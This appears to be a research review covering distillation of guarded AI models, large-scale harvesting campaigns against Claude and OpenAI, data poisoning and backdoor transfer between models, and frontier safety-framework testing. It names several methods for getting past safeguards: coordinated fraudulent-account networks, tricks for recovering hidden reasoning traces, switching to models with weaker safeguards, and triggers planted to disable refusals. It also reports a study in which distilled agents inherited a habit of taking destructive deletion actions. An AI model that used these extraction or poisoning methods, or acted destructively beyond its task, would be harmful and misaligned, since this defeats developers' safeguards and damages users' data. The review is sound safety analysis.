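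Errors that the judge misses would inflate the PGR if the student makes more of them than Claude does. If both make them at the same rate, both scores are too high, but the ratio may be about right. However, a small model trained on expert answers could well learn to write fluent, specific instructions and still get the details wrong. The judge would then overrate the student more than Claude, and the true gap recovered would be smaller. The drop in performance with inorganic chemistry shows that fluency alone doesn't earn a high score, but it doesn't rule out some inflation.

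The judge passed a third test more convincingly. The researchers used both methods to score published, expert-checked laboratory procedures for harmless compounds alongside the models' answers. In the anchored comparison, the published procedures scored 4.6, Claude 2.6 and Llama 0.8. Under the rubrics, Claude matched 82% of keywords, while the published procedures and Llama each matched about 40%. These tasks were unusually difficult for a model, so the test probably exaggerates how bad rubrics are. Even after training, Llama scored only 1.41 on tasks of this kind, so the students' gains look modest beside the published procedures.

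Longer answers tend to score higher on both measures. On one task, the researchers estimated that doubling the usual length of Llama's answers to match Claude's could have produced an apparent gain of 44% with no improvement in content. They therefore steered every model towards answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter. Only the early experiment on the amount of data lacked these controls, so its results are less reliable.

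The error margins also understate the real uncertainty. They reflect how much a model's answers vary across repeated attempts at the same tasks. Results varied a great deal from task to task, so the average might be different with another set of eight tasks, and the margins don't account for that.

Nobody carried out any of the written procedures, and no novices took part. An attacker would also have to obtain materials and equipment without being noticed, and recognise when something had gone wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the safety testing of a new model, uses multiple-choice questions for chemistry and warns that higher accuracy doesn't by itself demonstrate an operational ability to make weapons. Grading whole procedures is closer to the real task than multiple choice, but the same warning applies. The experiments are good evidence that training on harmless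 data improves a model's harmful written advice, but much weaker evidence about how many more people could act on that advice.

### Related evidence

No independent group seems to have repeated these experiments, but other studies bear on parts of the result.

To estimate how dangerous an attacker could make an open-weight model, OpenAI trained its own, gpt-oss, directly on biology and cybersecurity to make it as capable as possible in both (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*). For biology, it used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, the model practised hacking exercises. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a guarded model that was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas.

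That result is reassuring about gpt-oss as it stood in August 2025, but it doesn't show how the same weights would perform after training on answers from guarded models that came out later, which is the question Kaunismaa and colleagues raise. Their method was fairly simple, and they expect that better-designed training tasks or reinforcement learning would recover more of the gap, so 38.8% shouldn't be read as an upper limit.

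*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) supports the more general point that a harmless-looking data set can change a student model in harmful ways. Its students learned from filtered records of a teacher with an unsafe habit of taking destructive actions, and they still picked up the habit. Unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and by 20 points over a control in another, with large differences between training runs. Kaunismaa's students gained a skill rather than a tendency, but the study's advice to test how the student behaves applies to both cases, because inspecting the training data may reveal nothing.

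It is still uncertain how far the chemistry results extend to other subjects. OpenAI's study of reasoning traces concerns cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an attack works. The results may be harder to transfer to biology, which Kaunismaa and colleagues list as an open question in their slides because it depends more on specific knowledge. Their only direct evidence comes from the one biology task among their eight, where training on harmless biology helped a good deal.

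## Harvesting outputs and reasoning at scale

Kaunismaa and colleagues trained their student models on a few thousand answers about one subject. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese companies of collecting answers and reasoning from American models by the million, covering most of what those models do well. Their reports are good evidence that large-scale harvesting takes place, but contain much less evidence that the models trained on the material became more dangerous.

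### How a harvesting campaign works

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so a developer there who wants to harvest its outputs has to get access through someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, describes proxy services that resell access to Claude and other leading models. Each service runs a large set of fraudulent accounts, spreads its customers' requests across them, and replaces any account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed harvesting with unrelated customers' requests, which made the harvesting harder to spot. In September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI described further methods in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation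 Campaigns* (2026). Companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

The harvester then sends requests in bulk, and each one usually looks ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

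Finally, the harvester cleans the collected text and trains a student on it. Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the examples. Reinforcement learning may follow, and the teacher can write practice tasks for it or grade the student's attempts.

Some companies can skip the first two steps, because proxy services often save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none of MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect exchanges for training. Closing accounts does not affect transcripts that a middleman has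 already stored.

The same resellers serve people with other aims. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform for life-science researchers that hid its location to use Claude. The platform's developers, who got Claude through resellers for their own work, had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model. None of the monitoring studies described earlier tested this kind of switch between providers. The platform sent each request whole, though, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not claim the researchers intended harm.

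### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A reasoning trace lets a student learn the teacher's method as well as its answers, as in the bicycle-shop example. It also includes false starts and corrections and provides much more text to learn from per question, so harvesters put some effort into getting it.

The methods became more direct during 2026. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces useful training text, but it may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used. By the summer, harvesters were trying to get the original reasoning. Claude's service gives customers a coded reference to its hidden reasoning, which their software sends back to continue a conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into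 full text in a new session. Another campaign began with more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, and the harvester used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

A model's judgements about answers are also valuable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes harvesters who ask a model to explain what it looks for when grading work, how it finds errors, and how it weighs different faults. Reinforcement learning needs a grader to score the student model's attempts, so a developer who can copy a good grader can reuse it without querying the teacher model again.

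### The campaigns Anthropic and OpenAI described

In February, Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it described further campaigns by seven companies. The table combines the two reports. The counts cover different periods, so they don't show how fast each company's harvesting grew.

| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | What it sought |
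|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, marking of answers, replies that avoid politically censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision, reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use by agents |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
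| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning traces, marking of answers, cybersecurity skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Claude's responses to sessions from Xiaomi's own users |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | Transcripts bought from vendors |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the February total. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The switch makes commercial sense, and it fits Kaunismaa and colleagues' finding that a newer teacher improves the same student more.

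Alibaba's campaign was much larger than the three campaigns in the February account combined. At its peak, it generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba used the reasoning it collected to train its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

The exchange totals overstate the amount of new training text by an unknown margin, because companies also used exchanges for other purposes. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and displayed Claude's answers as though its own Kimi model had written them. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training, but it was also using Claude to run its product. Zhipu sent about 3 million exchanges during ten days in June, mostly to clean material it had already harvested. Transcripts that a company bought from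 a middleman, however, may be missing from its total.

Anthropic says it made these attributions with high confidence. In February it cited matching internet addresses, shared infrastructure, and request data that corresponded to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that industry partners had seen the same actors in some cases. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

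The campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September was far smaller. Suspicious activity began at a low level at the start of July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that fitted one extraction pattern, sent by more than 4,000 users, and it eventually connected more than 15,000 users to similar prompts. It had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out.

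That is about four requests per user, so an alarm for heavy use by individual accounts would probably have missed the campaign. If every request had succeeded, 16,000 traces would be more than enough to train a student model on a narrow subject. But the requests were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, and OpenAI gave no success rate.

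OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to the same group. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to add anything "for security reasons". There is better evidence for the method. Independent researchers tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and found that a weaker model could write out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the findings.

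Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* (2026) suggests that Moonshot might have used OpenAI's models to help train Kimi K3. This campaign is an unlikely source, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge in requests. Only the low-volume activity of early July came before the release, and that left little time for training. Moonshot could have used the material for a later model or harvested other material earlier.

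Other developers' figures suggest that these cases are not isolated. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* that by November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

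### The US agencies' advisory

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI goes further than the companies' accounts. The agencies name six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) and say these developers took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also claim that distillation is the core of the developers' strategy for building models. The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, reported by ASIS International, which described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

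Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek harvested twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. DeepSeek couldn't have harvested either from the public service by mid-2025.

The problem is worse for DeepSeek's original V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025. None of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list was publicly available by then, so only the older GPT models could have contributed. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which don't match the names of any OpenAI products.

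The agencies may have made innocent mistakes, grouping the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek issued during 2025 under the original names and giving the wrong end date. DeepSeek may well have harvested outputs, and Anthropic separately reports that it did. But the advisory isn't reliable evidence about which American model contributed to which DeepSeek model. This matters for its argument that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of harvested data. The figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, so only data harvested before December 2024 could affect it.

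The section on Moonshot has weaknesses too. It lists gpt-oss-20b as a source, although OpenAI released that model's weights for anyone to use. It also says Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report says only one of its distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and it describes Zhipu trying to harvest Fable and giving up. Its description of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus models but not Fable. The agencies may have information that Anthropic didn't publish, but Anthropic's report doesn't support their claim that Moonshot used Fable.

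The agencies infer their central claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development, from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A developer could send millions of requests and still get most of its progress from its own research, computing power and data. Measuring how much harvesting contributed would require comparing models trained with and without the harvested material.

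### Denials and the counter-charge

China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The foreign ministry accused the US of smearing China. Moonshot had denied in July that Kimi K3 was made by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied the company's models, Tom's Hardware reports.

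The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, and the US agencies say so too. They object to fraudulent accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breach of terms, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address. The ministry's claim that the allegations lack a factual basis is harder to assess, because the accusers have published few of their records.

The commerce ministry also countered that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models". ITPro's *What is AI distillation?* repeats this from a Reuters report without naming any American company or model. At least one American company has openly distilled a Chinese model. CTGT, which sells AI systems to businesses, trained a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and published the results. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, and distilling those models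 involves no covert access or breach of terms where the licence allows it.

The counter-charge also matters less for safety. Anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight Chinese model can already download it, so an American copy gives them little that is new. But a copy of a guarded model can give them its skills without the safeguards.

A stronger charge of hypocrisy concerns training data. Computer Weekly notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faced 12 copyright cases in New York. It asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own, and none had answered by publication. The charge weakens the American companies' complaint about unfair copying, but it does not affect whether harvesting spreads dangerous capabilities.

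### Whether dangerous capability transfers

Anthropic makes the broadest claim. It says that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cybersecurity, even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. It also says distillation can greatly improve a student model's coding, reasoning and work as an agent with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The report includes no scores, test names or descriptions of the student models.

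The first claim is plausible, since better general reasoning helps with most technical work. But in the chemistry experiments, transfer fell quickly as the training data's subject moved away from the target. Harvesting campaigns are far larger, use stronger teacher models and often collect reasoning traces, so their material might transfer more widely. Anthropic would need to publish its results for anyone to judge.

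Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu ran a campaign to acquire a sensitive skill directly. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had another US company's best model solve them, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions. They had first tried Claude Fable, but switched to these other models because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Hacking exercises are also a standard way to train people who defend computer systems, so the campaign doesn't establish that Zhipu wanted to help attackers. Anthropic doesn't report how much the campaign improved GLM 5.3's hacking ability.

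#### OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces

A study OpenAI described on 20 November 2026 comes closer to measuring transfer. It compared two versions of one student model, both trained on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other on what users see, including summaries.

After supervised fine-tuning, the version trained on exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. After OpenAI trained both versions further with reinforcement learning, that version was ahead only at the highest inference budget tested, meaning the most computation a model could use while answering. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the other version did better at lower budgets. Asianet Newsable mentions only that the advantage persisted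 at higher budgets, which makes the result sound more one-sided than it was.

It isn't obvious why the order reversed. Perhaps a student trained on full traces learns to reason at length and does badly when it has to stop early. Or perhaps reinforcement learning let the other student discover useful methods through practice, so it no longer needed the teacher's. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that earlier studies disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a model's reasoning more when used alone.

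OpenAI concludes that protecting the exact reasoning may limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. The result at the highest budget partly supports this, because a serious attacker would probably pay for more computation. But it is a single result at the edge of the tested range, and the lead might grow or disappear at higher budgets.

The comparison also doesn't show how much a student gains from answers and summaries alone, which matters more for a safety framework. Both students learned from the same teacher, so the difference between them measures only what exact reasoning adds. In a hypothetical example, a student scores 20 before training, 50 after training on what users see, and 55 after training on exact reasoning. Hiding the reasoning would then prevent only 5 points of a 35-point gain. If the middle score were 25, it would prevent 30 of the 35 points, so hiding a model's reasoning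 would protect a dangerous skill much better.

#### Skills without safeguards

American developers warn that a distilled model acquires the teacher's skills without its safeguards. CTGT partly tested this with a DeepSeek model, using political censorship in place of safety training. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to 76 questions on topics sensitive in China with its answers to matched questions on other topics. Its answers to the sensitive questions were about 45 points more censored. Models that CTGT trained on DeepSeek's outputs became better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from.

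This supports the view that a student can learn a skill from a teacher without learning to avoid the same topics. However, in finance, a student trained on its own outputs scored the same as the one trained on DeepSeek's, so the improvement there may not have depended on a stronger teacher. In the chemistry experiments, students trained on their own answers improved little or got worse. CTGT sells models of this kind, so it has an interest in showing that they are capable and free of Chinese censorship.

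Missing safeguards would be weak evidence that a model came from distillation. A company that trains a model entirely on its own data may also do little safety training, and a company that distils a guarded model can add strong protections afterwards. An open-weight Kimi or Qwen model that readily answered dangerous questions would be a danger to the public whatever its origin. To show that harvesting caused the danger, a researcher would need to train the same base model with and without the harvested material and compare how well each version performs the harmful task. Neither the accused companies nor their accusers have published such a comparison for any of the 2026 campaigns.

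## Poisoned training data as a route between models

Data poisoning gives a model something its developer doesn't want, usually a bias, a bad habit or a backdoor, whereas in a harvesting campaign the company that trains the student wants what it takes from the teacher. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a particular word or string, the trigger, appears in the prompt. Some backdoors switch off a model's refusals. Poisoning seldom makes a model more skilful, partly because teaching a skill takes a lot of good training data, which most developers would welcome.

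A poisoning attack involves several models when one model's outputs are the poisoned training data for another. For example, an attacker could give a model a hidden preference, have it answer thousands of ordinary questions, and publish the answers as a free training set. A dangerous tendency can also spread by accident if a company distils a model without knowing that the model has it. Many other poisoning attacks involve only one model, such as when a person writes poisoned documents by hand and puts them online.

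### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, including repeat runs, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

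Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The larger models were no harder to poison, even though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

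The researchers chose gibberish, which is a nuisance rather than a danger, because they could measure it without training the model further. In a second experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

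The researchers' fine-tuning experiment is closer to a real threat. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Jailbroken language models helped produce the harmful answers in the training set, so one model's outputs did poison another. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

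Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 documents to them is an extrapolation.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter could in principle find documents full of gibberish, but it would find nothing in the training data behind subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They removed explicit references to the animal, discarded malformed or out-of-range lists, and trained a student model on the rest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains that the student sometimes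 picked up the obsession, and could answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-class models and Qwen2.5-7B, but the teacher and student had to start from the same base model. When they trained Qwen on GPT-4o's data, the effect almost disappeared. Their mathematical explanation is that making the teacher prefer cats moves its weights slightly in some direction. Training a copy of the original model to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any topic, then tends to move the copy's weights in a similar direction, which gives it the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity and suggests that transfer fails between different models because they represent concepts differently.

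More recent experiments loosen the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on number lists. They counted a student as affected only if it favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The table gives some of their results.

| Teacher and student | Share of students affected | Median gain among those affected |
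|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, trained on the data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer through number lists can therefore occur without a shared base model, but it is much weaker. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

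Student-teacher pairs with the same base model no longer had a consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher can get these probabilities, while a company collecting a closed model's outputs usually gets only text.

Part of the hidden signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

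### Unsafe habits and filtered data

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way as a love of cats. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* gives the most detail on how this might work in an agent. Its students picked up a destructive habit from filtered records. The researchers trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports, and the researchers removed every plan that contained a word related to deletion or named a destructive tool.

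The student trained on the remaining plans was then given ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, that it could handle by deleting or archiving. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs, which gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When its tools actually ran, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions instead.

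Adding a language model to check the plans removed only one of 1,200 and didn't weaken the habit. The keyword filter may even have helped pass the habit on, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. The student might have learned from which tasks were left, though the researchers couldn't confirm this.

Training made these students more likely to delete files, which the original model could already do, but it didn't make them more capable. They scored slightly lower than the original model on a test of general knowledge and slightly higher on a test of school mathematics. When a prompt explicitly forbade deletion, they nearly always complied.

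The evidence that this habit passes between model families is weak. A Qwen student with a Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% without the training, but the rate in one of its three runs was well below the untrained model's.

#### Poison that works on other companies' models

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) give much better evidence of transfer between different base models in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly. They removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, then any in which a language model detected the slightest positive feeling towards it. The remaining data looked like short, dull answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

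GPT-4.1 trained on poisoned answers written by Google's Gemma 3 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of tests, even after a random tenth of the data had been removed. Models trained on clean data hardly ever named Reagan or the attack's other targets. When another model paraphrased every answer, the rate fell only to 60%. The attack also worked on several other model families, though unevenly. One Qwen model named Reagan 96% of the time, and a newer Gemma model 6%.

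Ordinary language may carry this kind of signal better than lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many of the same associations from their training text, so wording that faintly suggests the target means something similar to all of them. The attack was stronger when the questions allowed more varied answers, which fits this explanation.

Their attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. Most of their training sets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, and when they mixed in clean ones, success depended on the poisoned share, with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 working about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The two teams planted different behaviors, which probably explains why this result seems to contradict Souly and colleagues. A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so the model learns little about it from clean data, whereas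 a general preference affects answers of every kind, so clean answers probably counteract it.

### Who receives the poison

#### A frontier developer

Frontier developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. That is more than 1,600 times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest model's training data, so an attacker could plausibly plant a trigger through the web. A hidden preference like the one for Reagan would need a large share of the fine-tuning data, so it would more likely come from a supplier of model-written training examples. The developer can test the finished model, but tests that don't include the trigger won't activate the backdoor.

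#### A company that distils

A company that distils another firm's model may inherit a backdoor from it, but ordinary backdoors transfer poorly. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six backdoored teacher models that answered harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The teachers did so in 10–93% of cases and their students in less than 6%, because the triggers rarely appeared in the distillation data. The researchers then built a trigger from several common words that had to appear together. Each word alone slightly raised the teacher's probability of a harmful reply, so a student trained on those probabilities learned to associate the words with harmful replies. This backdoor worked in students up to about 60% of the time.

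Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found that whether a student model picks up its teacher's backdoor depends heavily on the method of distillation. They gave teachers a backdoor that made them refuse ordinary requests when a trigger was present. Students trained on the teachers' text refused no more often than before, but one student trained on its teacher's output probabilities refused 85.5% of the time when the trigger was present. A company that trains only on another model's text therefore seems fairly safe from this kind of backdoor if the trigger never appears in its prompts.

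If the trigger does appear in the training prompts, checking the teacher model isn't enough. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 150 of 3,000 training prompts. Llama and Gemma students learned to refuse requests that ended with the trigger, even when the researchers replaced the teacher's answers with human-written ones and used a fixed refusal for each prompt containing the trigger. The smaller Qwen student learned this backdoor only when trained with a teacher. If a company collects a guarded model's answers to train a copy, the model's developer may also alter those answers on purpose to make the copy worse.

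#### The user of an open-weight model

The user of an open-weight model receives whatever earlier developers put into it, and often can't see the training data. An attacker can also upload a backdoored model. In tests by De Muri and colleagues, one backdoored model that other researchers had posted publicly answered 93.3% of harmful requests that included its trigger. Such a backdoor could hurt a business that builds a public chatbot on the model, but it offers little to people who want to misuse the model, since they can remove its refusals themselves.

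Users could question a model before relying on it, though this had mixed results in tests by Draganov and colleagues. Direct questions raised suspicion in every evaluation of a model with a bias towards Reagan that needed no trigger, but also in 30% of evaluations of an unpoisoned model. They were much less effective when the bias appeared only after a trigger.

### Whether poisoning can pass on a skill

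Experiments provide good evidence that one model can pass a disposition to another through data that looks harmless, at least when the researchers control most of the training. The evidence for passing on a skill this way is thin, and comes mainly from Mansurov and colleagues. They trained teacher models on the questions and answers of science tests, then trained student models only on lists of numbers the teachers produced. One test was GPQA, a set of 198 difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Their smallest student rose from 26.3% to 29.8%, while a student whose teacher had not been trained on the test reached 28.3%, a difference of three questions.

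The same student did better on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. It scored 56.3% after learning from the specially trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% after learning from an ordinary teacher's. The teacher had trained on separate questions, so it couldn't have passed on memorised answers. But the Gemma students hardly improved on this test, and most of the results come from a single training run. The student that improved may also have become better at multiple-choice questions without learning any science. None of these experiments gave a model a dangerous skill it had lacked. Kaunismaa and colleagues improved their students' chemistry, but they used data that was openly about chemistry.

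Poisoning is more likely to unlock a dangerous capability in a strong model than to transfer one to a weaker model. An attacker who planted a trigger that switched off a strong guarded model's refusals could use the skills it already had, without training a weaker model to imitate them. The fine-tuning experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo demonstrate this on a small scale. In a commercial service, though, the attacker would still have to get requests past the developer's classifiers, which the trigger doesn't switch off.

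## What the frameworks' capability tests count

To decide whether a new model is dangerous, a developer works out how someone could cause great harm with it and tests whether it has the required abilities. The testers try to draw out as much ability as a real attacker could, and the developer then judges whether the results put the model over a threshold. A second model could change the result of any of these steps. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta mention other companies' models mostly for comparison, and seldom as tools an attacker might use alongside the new one.

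OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has been at version 2 since 15 April 2025, and on 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The other three frameworks are newer. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is dated 7 April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is dated 17 April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

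### From a threat scenario to a verdict

Meta begins with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as the spread of known chemical or biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. It describes scenarios that could lead to that outcome, lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to them, and designs tests of those abilities. OpenAI works in much the same order, but tracks only threats that meet five conditions. One is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale or at the same cost without frontier AI. Anthropic describes the dangerous ability itself but doesn't specify the tests in detail, because it doesn't think it can while AI is developing so fast.

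In the first version of its framework, from February 2025, Meta looked mainly for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which it defines as being the essential controlling factor in an outcome. In version 2, from April 2026, Meta looks for models that would "substantially contribute" to one, which it defines as being a material factor. If a guarded model supplies half the skill for an attack and another model supplies the rest, the guarded model could easily count under the new standard but not under the old one.

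Meta's cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking exercises, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and stops testing. This is a fairly low bar, since a model that solves a given exercise on only 13% of single attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten ($1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$). A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high" until it has gone through harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines without setting off standard alarms. But a model that falls just short of 75% by itself gets no further testing, even if it would have scored well above 75% when working with another model.

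OpenAI runs both automated tests with pre-set warning scores and slower studies, such as laboratory work by outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations" followed by a broader assessment, in which it identifies risks, analyses the model's capabilities and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable.

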